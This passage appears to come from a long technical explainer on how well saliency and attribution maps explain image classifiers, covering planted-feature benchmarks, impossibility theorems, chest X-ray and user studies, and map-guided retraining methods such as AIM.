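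Researchers still use the scrambling test, but with less confidence. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambles the last three layers of a VGG16 network and, citing the test's known shortcomings, treats the result as a "complementary diagnostic tool". That seems appropriate, because maps that stay the same after complete scrambling cannot reflect what the weights have learned, but a change in the maps could also come from noise.

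Adebayo and colleagues did not test mask optimisation, and anyone who does will need to check that the size penalty doesn't distort the result. In *Feature Accentuation*, the picture stopped changing as more layers were randomised, because the penalty term came to dominate the objective. The same could happen in a mask search. If randomising the layers left every region adding less than 2 points to the score, a search with λ = 2 would return an empty map. The method would pass the test because that map differs from the original, but the difference would only show that λ was too large for the new scores. The tester should adjust λ until the search marks something.

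### Planting the answer

Another approach is to build the images, and sometimes the model, so that the deciding feature is known in advance. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, made an early such benchmark and found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features.

It is hard to ensure that the network uses the planted feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that in Yang's benchmark a network could do its task perfectly from the background and ignore the planted object. They found a similar flaw in a later benchmark with dogs and birds on different backgrounds. The background was supposed to decide the label, but a trained network could also get high accuracy from the animal alone, so a map that marked the animal might have been right.

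Their own design leaves the network no alternative.

1. Take photographs of two bird species and give each picture a new label by tossing a coin. Nothing in the original pictures now predicts the label.
2. Alter a known region of every picture that has the positive label, for example by adding a watermark. Leave the other pictures alone.
3. Train a network. If it labels over 95% of new pictures correctly, it must be using the alteration.
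4. Make a map, and calculate how much of its total weight lies in the region F where the alteration can occur:

Attr(F) = (sum of |s_i| over the pixels in F) / (sum of |s_i| over all pixels)

Here s_i is the value the map gives to pixel i. A correct map should score close to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, using five kinds of alteration: blur, noise, watermarks, and changes of brightness or hue. Seventy networks passed the 95% mark. Of the five attribution methods they tried, SHAP did best. It approximates a rule from economics that adds inputs in every possible order and averages the results. On average, SHAP put 69% of its weight in the right region, but a map with evenly spread weight would have scored 40%, because those regions covered 40% of the picture.

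The methods were often better at marking a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing. A network can classify a picture as negative because it has no watermark, and the evidence is then an ordinary patch of background. Similarly, if a classifier gave a food picture a low score for ice cream because there was no cone, a map would have nothing obvious to mark.

Zhou and colleagues also made maps at several points during training. As accuracy rises, the network must depend more on the alteration, so a good method should assign more importance to it. Only SHAP did this consistently, and only for watermarks.

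This design shows where the evidence is, but not how much each of several features contributes. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses this with computer-drawn images of 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A bird can be redrawn without its beak, showing whatever was behind it. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so removing a beak does not produce an image unlike those the network was trained on, as grey patches and other fills can.

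They take the importance of part j to be the fall in the class's logit when that part disappears:

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

For each picture, they rank the five parts once by this value and once by the map, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. They also keep only the parts that the map marks and check whether the label stays the same, then remove those parts and check whether it changes. These are the sufficiency and necessity tests from the invented classifier, without the fill.

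Another test in FunnyBirds is relevant to the ice cream and waffle maps. Hesse and colleagues choose two wrong classes that each share a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. One might share its beak and tail, and the other its wings and feet. The map for each wrong class should give more weight to the parts that class shares with the bird. They leave out pictures where the network itself does not respond to the parts this way.

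Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work on any network, although the order of the methods varied by network. RISE and Grad-CAM tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. The methods usually found the important areas, but none reliably ranked them by importance.

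Some of that weakness may come from the standard itself. If either the beak or the tail alone is enough for the label, both get an importance of zero, as the swirl and the shop sign did under occlusion. A map that correctly marked both would then score lower. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately.

### Sixteen tools and an edge detector

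Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults in networks trained on ordinary photographs. They pasted a small patch into about one of every 3,000 training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture then made the network predict "bullfrog", and a clownfish made it predict "albatross". Two other patches worked only in pictures of one class. For instance, a strawberry made the network predict "goose" for a picture of a red wolf. Each patch fooled the network on at least 80% of the pictures it was meant for.

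They then ran 16 attribution tools from a standard software library on 100 pictures containing patches, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 network. They calculated the correlation between each map's values and the true position of the patch, and included an edge detector for comparison.

Of the 16 tools, only occlusion, a simple method, consistently beat the edge detector. This is a poor result for the field, because the patch was in plain view and the network responded strongly to it.

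The result is limited because the patches suited occlusion, which works poorly for very small features, very large ones, and features that matter only in combination. The correlation also favors tools that mark the entire patch. If a quarter of the emoji were enough to trigger "bullfrog" and a mask search marked exactly that quarter, the correlation would be only 0.48 for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, even though the map would correctly show a region sufficient for the prediction. Casper and colleagues doubt that failure on their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool.

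### Where the methods stand now

Newer benchmarks have extended these designs more than they have overturned the results. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted FunnyBirds to black silhouettes, time series and tables. They tested nine methods and report significant limitations. Their settings may have contributed to these limitations, at least for the silhouettes. In that test, they gave KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, 25 samples. They gave RISE 600 random masks, far fewer than the thousands Petsiuk and colleagues used.

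*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles, some very small, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background does not predict the class, so any background that a map marks counts as an error. This assumes that the network does not use the background, which is reasonable if it has learned the task well.

*AttributionLab* (2023) uses an entirely synthetic test setting. It says this setting may seem primitive compared with real networks, but recommends using it to test methods before anyone relies on them. The invented yogurt classifier serves the same purpose on a smaller scale.

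None of the tests by Zhou, Hesse, Casper, Miró-Nicolau and their colleagues included a mask search like the one Leap Labs seems to use. The best recent comparison of mask searches, by Trędowicz and colleagues, has no planted answer. It compared methods on a vision transformer with a 10% test, in which only the highest-ranked pixels keep their original content.

| Method | Type | Target-class probability with 10% of pixels kept |
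|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | Mask search | 74.2% |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients along a path | 51.0% |
| iGOS++ | Mask search guided by integrated gradients | 42.8% |
| Extremal perturbation | Mask search with a fixed area | 23.7% |
| SmoothGrad | Averaged gradients | 14.3% |

Mask searches ranked both first and next to last in this comparison, so optimising a mask doesn't guarantee a good map. SEAMS has an advantage because it searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the output, which is what the test rewards. We can't tell from these results where the Leap Labs engine would rank.

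### What the impossibility theorems prove

A benchmark can only reveal failures in the cases it contains, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a whole family of methods cannot be used to reliably answer certain questions, whichever image the user chooses.

The family consists of methods with two properties. A method is complete if its credits φ₁ to φ_p for the p features add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the average output for a baseline:

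φ₁ + … + φ_p = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The questions are about what happens when a feature changes, such as whether redder berries would raise or lower the waffle score. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and almost any way outside it. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet this condition.

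The argument is easiest to follow with a single feature, the redness r of the berries. Suppose r is 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, and the question is about values of r from 0.9 to 1.1.

1. Take a classifier A whose waffle score equals r. Redder berries raise the score.
2. Take a classifier B whose score falls from 1.1 to 0.9 as r goes from 0.9 to 1.1. Redder berries lower the score.
3. The question does not restrict B outside this range, so let its score start at 0 when r is 0 and climb in a straight line to 1.1 at r = 0.9.
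4. Both classifiers now score 1 for the picture and 0 for the baseline. Completeness therefore gives redness a credit of 1 in both.
5. Someone who sees only the credit must give the same answer for A and B, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

A credit of zero also does not show that the score is independent of a feature. If B's score were 1 at r = 0, redness would get no credit, even though the score would still depend on it near r = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument to pictures with many features by constructing models that depend on only one of them and using linearity.

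They state the result in the language of hypothesis tests. Let specificity be the user's lowest chance of a right answer among all models that behave like A near the picture, and sensitivity the lowest chance among all models that behave like B. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so these maps offer no better guarantee than guessing without looking at the model.

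This result describes the worst case, and training might seldom produce a classifier as awkward as B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image collections, and checked whether the credits predicted the effect of small changes. On the images, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, but so were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. But Bilodeau and colleagues altered one pixel at a time, and hardly anyone reads a map pixel by pixel, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a map can find a region such as the berries.

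The theorem does not cover mask optimisation, because the values in a mask do not add up to a change in the score. For frozen yogurt at λ = 2, the finished mask is 1 on the swirl and 0 elsewhere, while the logit rises by 7 from the empty picture to the full one. Bilodeau and colleagues list Fong and Vedaldi's mask search among methods that have worked better in practice than SHAP and integrated gradients on many tasks, but they add that there is still no mathematical account of when such methods are reliable.

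The search for a mask runs the classifier only on the blends it visits. Two classifiers with the same scores and gradients on those blends will get the same map from the same starting point, however much they differ on other pictures. So we can't use a waffle map made from blurred and unblurred berries to predict how redder berries would affect the waffle score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then testing it directly by running the model on many altered inputs. Their example is a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the watermark shifts the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The plain gradient is also provably reliable if the change is small enough.

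*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features tend to occur together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose berries and syrup nearly always appear together on waffles. One network might learn to rely on the berries and another, just as accurate, on the syrup, so no single ranking would be true of both. The paper proposes averaging over many models, but the result doesn't describe any one of them. The theorem doesn't rule out a correct map for the classifier in Jamil's video, but it is a reason not to expect the same map after retraining.

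### Checking a single map

Zhou and colleagues advise doing a "dry run" before applying a method to the model of interest. For the waffle map, a user could take pictures of two foods, assign the labels by coin toss, paste berries into every picture labelled "waffles", and train a classifier. If the classifier does well on new pictures made the same way, it must be using the berries. If a method fails to mark the berries here, there is little reason to trust it on the yogurt picture. Success would be weaker evidence, because a cue that determines every label is easier to find than one that only slightly changes a score.

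The user can then test the map itself. The table gives the results to expect if the invented classifier's waffle map correctly marks the berries.

| Check | Waffle logit or map | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search with other seeds, fills and penalties | The berries stay marked for any λ below 3 | The swirl, cup and table stay unmarked |
| Show only the berries | The logit stays at 0 | With only the cup visible, it is −3 |
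| Edit out the berries | The logit falls from 0 to −3 | With only the cup edited out, it stays at 0 |

Repeating the search is the easiest check. Some variation is normal, as the repeated SEAMS searches showed. If one run marks the berries and another marks the cup, both may be right, since either region may be enough for the prediction. Hiding both at once will show whether they are interchangeable. Another check is to change the fill, preferably from a flat colour to blur or generated content, because changing it from grey to black is a weak test.

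Leap Labs doesn't document a setting for the fill or the size penalty, so people using its engine may not be able to vary them. Users can still run the other two checks, which require only the finished map and the classifier.

A user can check a map by showing the classifier only the marked region and filling the rest of the picture with something the search did not use. Trędowicz and colleagues warn that a mask from their method is sufficient only together with the material that replaced the rest of the picture. The user should follow the target class's logit rather than the predicted label. With only the berries visible, the invented classifier still predicts frozen yogurt, but the waffle logit is as high as it was for the full picture. A region of the same size and shape from elsewhere in the picture is a good control, because the outline and the fill may affect the score by themselves.

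Editing the region takes more work but comes closest to answering what people want to know. The rest of the picture stays normal, and the user can choose an edit that fits the question, such as removing the berries, replacing them with nuts, or turning them from red to blue. Writing down the expected result first helps, because almost any change in a score is easy to explain afterwards. If the waffle logit doesn't change, the map may be wrong, or something else in the picture may be providing the same evidence, which the user can test by editing both. The result applies only to that picture, so to support a claim about how the classifier treats berries in general, the user needs to make the same edit on several dozen pictures, including some in which no map has marked the berries.

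## Do the maps help people find a classifier's faults?

The best example of an isolation map exposing a fault comes from *ML Interpretability*, in which a tank classifier's map marked the sky but not the tank. If the map is right, the classifier could easily have missed a tank under a blue sky, and the 98% it gave for "tank" did not reveal this weakness. After the classifier was trained further on more varied pictures, its map marked the tank.

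However, Jamil already suspected the sky when he made the first map. He had used Leap Labs' engine to generate a prototype for "tank", which showed something grey and cloud-like, with no gun or wheels. From this he guessed that the tanks in the training pictures had all stood under cloudy skies, and the map later supported his guess. Leap Labs also seems to have deliberately built in the fault, because its tutorial follows a well-known story about a network that learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

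Jamil doesn't report either model's accuracy on tanks photographed in other weather. Ten photographs of tanks on sunny days and ten of empty fields under cloud would probably have revealed the first model's fault without any map. They would also have shown whether the retraining worked, which the second map only suggests.

The old story is probably a legend. In one version, an army trains an early neural network on pictures of woods with and without tanks. *Detecting Tanks* quotes this version from a 1992 publication that already calls it a legend. In an email reproduced in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin traced the story to a remark he made after a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He had pointed out that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. In the Leap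 Labs tutorial, the pictures with tanks are the cloudy ones. The versions contradict one another in other ways too, and nobody has traced the story to a network that failed like this.

### Faults in medical classifiers

Faults that nobody planted are better evidence. Achtibat and colleagues found one when their split maps showed that an ImageNet classifier used a watermark as evidence for the class "safe". *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner. A map might well have missed this, because a scanner can affect the whole picture and leave no particular region to mark.

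Many hospitals would want to use maps more routinely, with a heat map next to each finding so that a doctor would notice when the classifier had used the wrong part of the picture. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps contain the information a doctor would need to do this. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, and ran both on new pictures from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a picture showed a particular condition. Between 47% and 66% of the conditions flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

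To measure whether a map fell in a sensible place, Chapagai and colleagues used this ratio:

E = (share of the map's weight inside the chest) / (share of the picture that the chest fills)

An evenly spread map has an E of 1. The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps had a median E between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct flags and false alarms.

They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct flag would have a higher E than a randomly chosen false one. A useless measure would score 50%. At the training hospital, E scored 48.4% for the convolutional network, while the classifier's own confidence (how far its score lay above the threshold for a flag) scored 64.6%. In Hanoi, E scored 61.8% and confidence scored 68.5%.

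Chapagai and colleagues also tuned an error detector at the training hospital. Adding E to its confidence measures improved it by at most about one percentage point at any site, and made it worse for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Maps concentrated on the chest, which have high E, went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so the detector's weight on E had the wrong sign there. About 57% of the flags in Hanoi were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest E lowered it to 50%.

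No doctors read the maps in this study, and a single ratio leaves out most of what a doctor would see. The result still makes sense, because a false alarm about a lung is usually triggered by something in the lung, so its map looks as plausible as the map for a correct prediction. Maps may be more useful for revealing that a classifier relies on a cue outside the body, such as a hospital tag. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm done by a biased model.

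Chapagai and colleagues found the most serious fault in the study without maps, by comparing the convolutional network's answers with radiologists' labels. At Stanford, the network detected fewer than 1% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the training hospital. It still ranked the Stanford images reasonably well, but the threshold for flagging oedema no longer suited them.

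### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know it was there. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to all the training pictures of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

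They compared maps using SSIM, the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised in the scrambling tests. As a rule of thumb, they treated values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the plain gradient and the tag.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged picture, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
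| Sound network on a tagged picture, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Faulty and sound networks on a picture without the tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The second row is the most worrying because the sound networks did not use the tag, yet their maps marked it almost as clearly as the faulty networks' maps did, and more clearly for dogs. Someone who saw such a map could easily reject a good model. For the blurred background, none of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the fault.

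Adebayo and colleagues conclude from comparisons like the third row that maps of ordinary pictures do not reveal an unknown tag. The evidence is less clear than they suggest, because 0.32 to 0.42 is mostly weak similarity by their own rule, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a user normally has only one network and no other maps to compare, and a difference between maps would not necessarily reveal a tag that is missing from the picture.

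They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. Without a warning or an explanation, the median rating was 4 for both the sound and the faulty model. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 4 for the sound model and 3 for the faulty one. The maps therefore made people more doubtful of the faulty model, but not enough to reject it.

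A warning did not change those two ratings. The faulty model received a median rating of 2 from only one group, the people who had been warned and used TCAV. This method measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names, such as a tag, so the user must already suspect that concept.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), reports a hopeful result for a marker that always appears in the same corner. A network trained with the marker on one class classified 98% of marked test pictures correctly, but only 63% of clean ones. On the clean pictures, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain gradient. A hot spot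 on an empty corner would look odd even to someone who didn't know about the marker. But the textbook warns that maps work "only if you know to check", and a cue that moves around the picture would not leave such an obvious trace.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

Maps help people in some cases. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether people who had seen maps could predict a classifier's answers to new pictures. They recruited 1,150 participants online. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some participants saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, so they could not read the answers off a map.

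One classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. This standard example of a fault was again deliberate, because the researchers chose training pictures that would produce it. The second classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the share of correct predictions in the last session.

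| What participants saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Predictions and a map made without the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Predictions and plain gradient maps | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Predictions and SmoothGrad maps | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Predictions and Grad-CAM maps | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

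Grad-CAM improved predictions by 21 points for huskies and wolves, a large effect after 15 examples. The map made without the classifier did not help, so the benefit did not come from just having something extra to look at. The gains were smaller for leaves, and no method helped significantly for foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Knowing that the classifier uses the ears doesn't help much if the two kinds of fox have nearly identical ears. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The methods with the best deletion scores were not the most useful to people, so a developer who picks a method by its benchmark score may pick one that helps users less.

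People often need to know whether a particular prediction is right. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of how well people can judge this, with 50 participants each. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps for bird pictures believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In another task, participants saw maps for four possible species, without the names, and chose the one they thought was right. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

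Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions, including wrong ones. Their study cannot quite establish this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations, and people may tend to believe a classifier anyway. The poor result on wrong predictions does not depend on such a comparison. Participants still valued the explanations, even though these hardly helped them catch errors. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

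*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to give precise ratings to vague qualities, and for how it presents classifiers that compare pictures with learned examples. Neither criticism weakens the Grad-CAM results much, since choosing one of four maps does not involve rating a vague quality.

People still missed most wrong predictions when given a different kind of explanation. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions with patches of training pictures that activate the same internal features. In its user study, 60 people per image collection judged whether predictions were right. They recognised 44.7% of the wrong predictions on ImageNet and 29.4% on bird pictures, fewer than the 50% expected from random guessing.

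Some newer studies measure opinions instead. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. High ratings would show that people like the maps, but they are weak evidence that people can use the maps to find faults, because HIVE showed that people can also trust a wrong prediction.

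### Would looking at examples work as well?

Stephen Casper, who led the benchmark with planted patches, doubts that attribution maps are of much practical use. Casper argued in 2023 that a map only shows which parts of a single input influence a model, and that anyone could learn the same thing by running the model on test images and noting which features go with which answers. Casper knew of no study that had compared the two approaches.

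Casper grants one exception, a 2022 study of a language classifier. Ziegler and colleagues marked the words that most influenced the classifier, and this helped people find changes that would fool it. The work took a lot of human effort, and people could only search for small changes to an existing example. Casper thinks an automated version might be useful one day.

The husky experiment partly answers this argument. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps did much better than those who saw only the examples. But everyone saw just 15 examples and could not choose them. A developer could look at hundreds and, after noticing a few mistakes, search for wolves on grass. A large 2021 user study by Nguyen and colleagues supports Casper's side. Adebayo and colleagues report that it found maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures.

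Developers can also examine examples systematically. *SpurLens* (2025), a method for models that handle both pictures and text, uses an object detector to rank pictures by whether they contain a suspected cue, then compares the model's performance at the top and bottom of the ranking. For 20 pairs of objects and cues, the performance differences it found had a correlation of 0.988 with those based on human labels. A developer could check the waffle classifier this way by comparing its performance on pictures of waffles with and without berries.

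Maps could reveal faults that this approach misses. If every tank in the test set stands under a cloudy sky, the classifier can get every picture right whether it uses the tank or the sky. If it uses the sky, an accurate map of just one of those pictures would highlight the sky. The developer would still need new or edited pictures to confirm the fault, but would know which ones to make.

### Using maps to correct a classifier

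Some researchers use maps to decide how to change the training data. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes a program that finds vehicles in infrared pictures. Adding computer-generated pictures to its training data raised its score on a standard measure of detection by 4.6 points, to 94.6%, for vehicles seen from unfamiliar angles. The researchers then used saliency maps to decide which parts of the generated vehicles to make more or less realistic, and the score rose to 96.1%.

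Other methods build the correction into training. *AIM*, by Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, describes several earlier ones. Many need a person to draw boxes or outlines around the objects, and then train the network to make its attribution maps agree with them. Another method hides the features that a trained network relies on most and trains it further, which forces it to find other evidence. A waffle classifier that relied on berries might then learn the grid pattern, but if it already relied on the grid, the method would hide the right evidence.

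People can also choose which concepts to remove from a classifier. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants look at the visual concepts a classifier uses, each with example patches, and mark those that do not focus on the right object. The classifier is then trained further without the marked concepts.

AIM, which dates from 2025, needs only the ordinary class labels. At several stages of a convolutional network, a small added network produces a mask of zeros and ones. The mask removes parts of the feature maps before the network makes its prediction. For difficult collections, training minimises

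classification loss + 6 · Σ (r − τ)²

Here r is the share of a mask that stays visible, τ is the target share, and the sum runs over the masks. τ starts at 100% and gradually falls to 25% or 35% during training. Alshami and colleagues expect that a network that can keep only part of a picture will keep the features that generalise best.

They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture shows the bird in its usual surroundings, and on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds are also misleading. The table shows a standard ConvNeXt network and two versions of AIM with a 35% target. The Waterbirds accuracy is for the hardest combination of bird and background. "On the bird" means the share of the Grad-CAM map's weight that falls on the bird.

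| Network | Waterbirds: accuracy | Waterbirds: on the bird | TravelingBirds: accuracy | TravelingBirds: on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.6% | 57.2% | 59.5% | 74.4% |
| AIM, masks at three stages | 77.1% | 57.2% | 71.5% | 72.6% |
| AIM, masks at two stages | 78.1% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.7% |

The gains in accuracy are large, but why the masks favour the bird is unclear. The background in these Waterbirds training pictures predicts the label perfectly, so a mask that kept only water or land would also lead to correct predictions. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have made birds easier to use. The masks also hide feature-map cells instead of pixels, and a cell over the bird can contain information about its surroundings.

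With masks at three stages, accuracy on Waterbirds nearly doubled, but the share of the map's weight on the bird did not increase. On TravelingBirds, accuracy rose by 12 points while that share fell slightly. A classifier can therefore become much less dependent on the background without any sign of this in its maps, so a developer who retrains a model like the tank classifier still needs to test it on tanks under different skies.
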